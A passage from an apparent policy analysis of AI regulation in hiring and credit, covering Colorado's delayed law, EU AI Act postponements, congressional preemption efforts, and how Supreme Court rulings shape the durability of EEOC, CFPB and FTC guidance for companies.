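Colorado's new law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, alongside California's privacy rules on automated decisions. Davis Wright Tremaine had warned that xAI's lawsuit could delay the Colorado law, but Zweifel-Keegan reported on November 20 that both dates still stood. Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser published draft rules in October and declined to postpone them. He offered companies a statement that he would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while they adjusted. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that such a statement does not bind future decisions and gives businesses no basis for planning. The Chamber asked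 for at least twelve months.

Crenshaw's objection is a good one, and the timing strengthens it. Weiser's last term ends in January 2027, so his successor will decide how to enforce the law almost as soon as it takes effect. A company that wants to know what the statute will mean in its first year has to rely on a nonbinding promise from a departing official, a weaker assurance than lenders got from the CFPB's circulars in 2022.

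### Delay in Europe and attempts at override in Congress

In May 2026, European Union negotiators also agreed to postpone most of the AI Act's duties for hiring software, credit-scoring software and similar high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and some parts of it, such as bans on certain uses and duties for makers of general-purpose models, already applied. American companies that sell in Europe therefore keep some obligations but have 16 more months to comply with those that most resemble the EEOC's and CFPB's old advice.

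Colorado and the EU both gave companies about two years to prepare. The delay was meant to make compliance easier, but it also gave opponents time to argue for changes before the laws had protected anyone who might defend them. Opponents of California's SB 53 had no comparable chance, because it took effect about three months after the governor signed it. A Colorado employer that began impact assessments in 2024 spent money preparing for a duty that never took effect, while one that waited avoided the expense. Companies that remember this will probably start later next time, especially if the effective date is far off.

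State legislatures have so far done more than the federal government to weaken state AI laws, though Congress has tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would have barred states for three years from laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That wording would have threatened SB 53 more than New York City's audit law, which concerns how employers use software. By December 2026 the direction had changed, and none of the three main proposals in Congress on advanced AI would override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*.

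### How the courts affect a signal's life

The EEOC and the CFPB could drop their advice so quickly because they did not have to ask for public comment first. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an agency may change an interpretation without public comment if it needed none to issue it. An agency can therefore withdraw within a day an interpretation that took months to draft.

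*Loper Bright* (2024), which freed courts from having to defer to agencies, affected guidance less than binding rules, because courts had reserved that deference mostly for the latter. Courts already gave guidance only as much weight as its reasoning justified, considering, among other things, whether the agency had been consistent. When an agency reverses itself, both its old and new positions persuade judges less. This weakens the EEOC's old advice and the CFPB's new reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

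*Loper Bright* matters more for Regulation B. Before that 2024 decision, lenders could have expected judges to accept a rule like the CFPB's April 2026 rule if the statute was unclear. Now judges will decide for themselves whether the statute covers disparate impact. The CFPB can still argue that Congress gave it broad power to write rules under the statute, and *Loper Bright* allows judges to respect such grants of power. Until an appeals court rules on this, lenders cannot know how much protection the new rule gives them beyond the good-faith defense.

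The Supreme Court has also let presidents take closer control of the agencies. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) it ruled that the president can fire the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau for any reason. In 2025 Trump removed two Democratic commissioners from the EEOC and both Democratic commissioners from the FTC. That September the Court allowed him to keep one of the FTC commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter, out of office while her lawsuit continued. Congress had given FTC commissioners staggered seven-year terms and limited each party to three of the five seats so that policy would change gradually, but a president who can remove the other party's commissioners can change it within weeks.

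As a result, companies can no longer rely on dissents to predict how a commission led by the other party would act. Ferguson's 2024 dissent in the Rytr case showed how a Republican majority would view that order. The vote on the July 2026 proposal was 2–0, so developers must guess how a Democratic commission would treat it. In the short run, though, closer White House control makes a signal more believable, because companies know that the commissioners and the White House agree.

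Some CFPB positions have changed with each administration. The bureau published a policy on "abusive" practices in January 2020 and rescinded it 14 months later under President Biden. It issued a new one in April 2023 and withdrew that in May 2025. A lender that expects this pattern will hesitate to make investments that pay off slowly. Suppose a testing system costs $300,000 and saves $10,000 a month in expected losses for as long as a circular stands, so that it pays for itself after 30 months. A lender that bought it when the CFPB published its 2022 circular would have been slightly ahead when the bureau withdrew its circulars in May 2025, while one that waited for the September 2023 circular would have lost about $100,000.

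The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, however, gives borrowers and the CFPB up to five years to sue, so a lender that denies someone credit in December 2026 could face a case until December 2031, almost three years into the next presidential term. Workers usually have only 180 or 300 days to file a charge with the EEOC. A lender therefore has more reason than an employer to consider what the next administration will think, unless the good-faith defense protects it.
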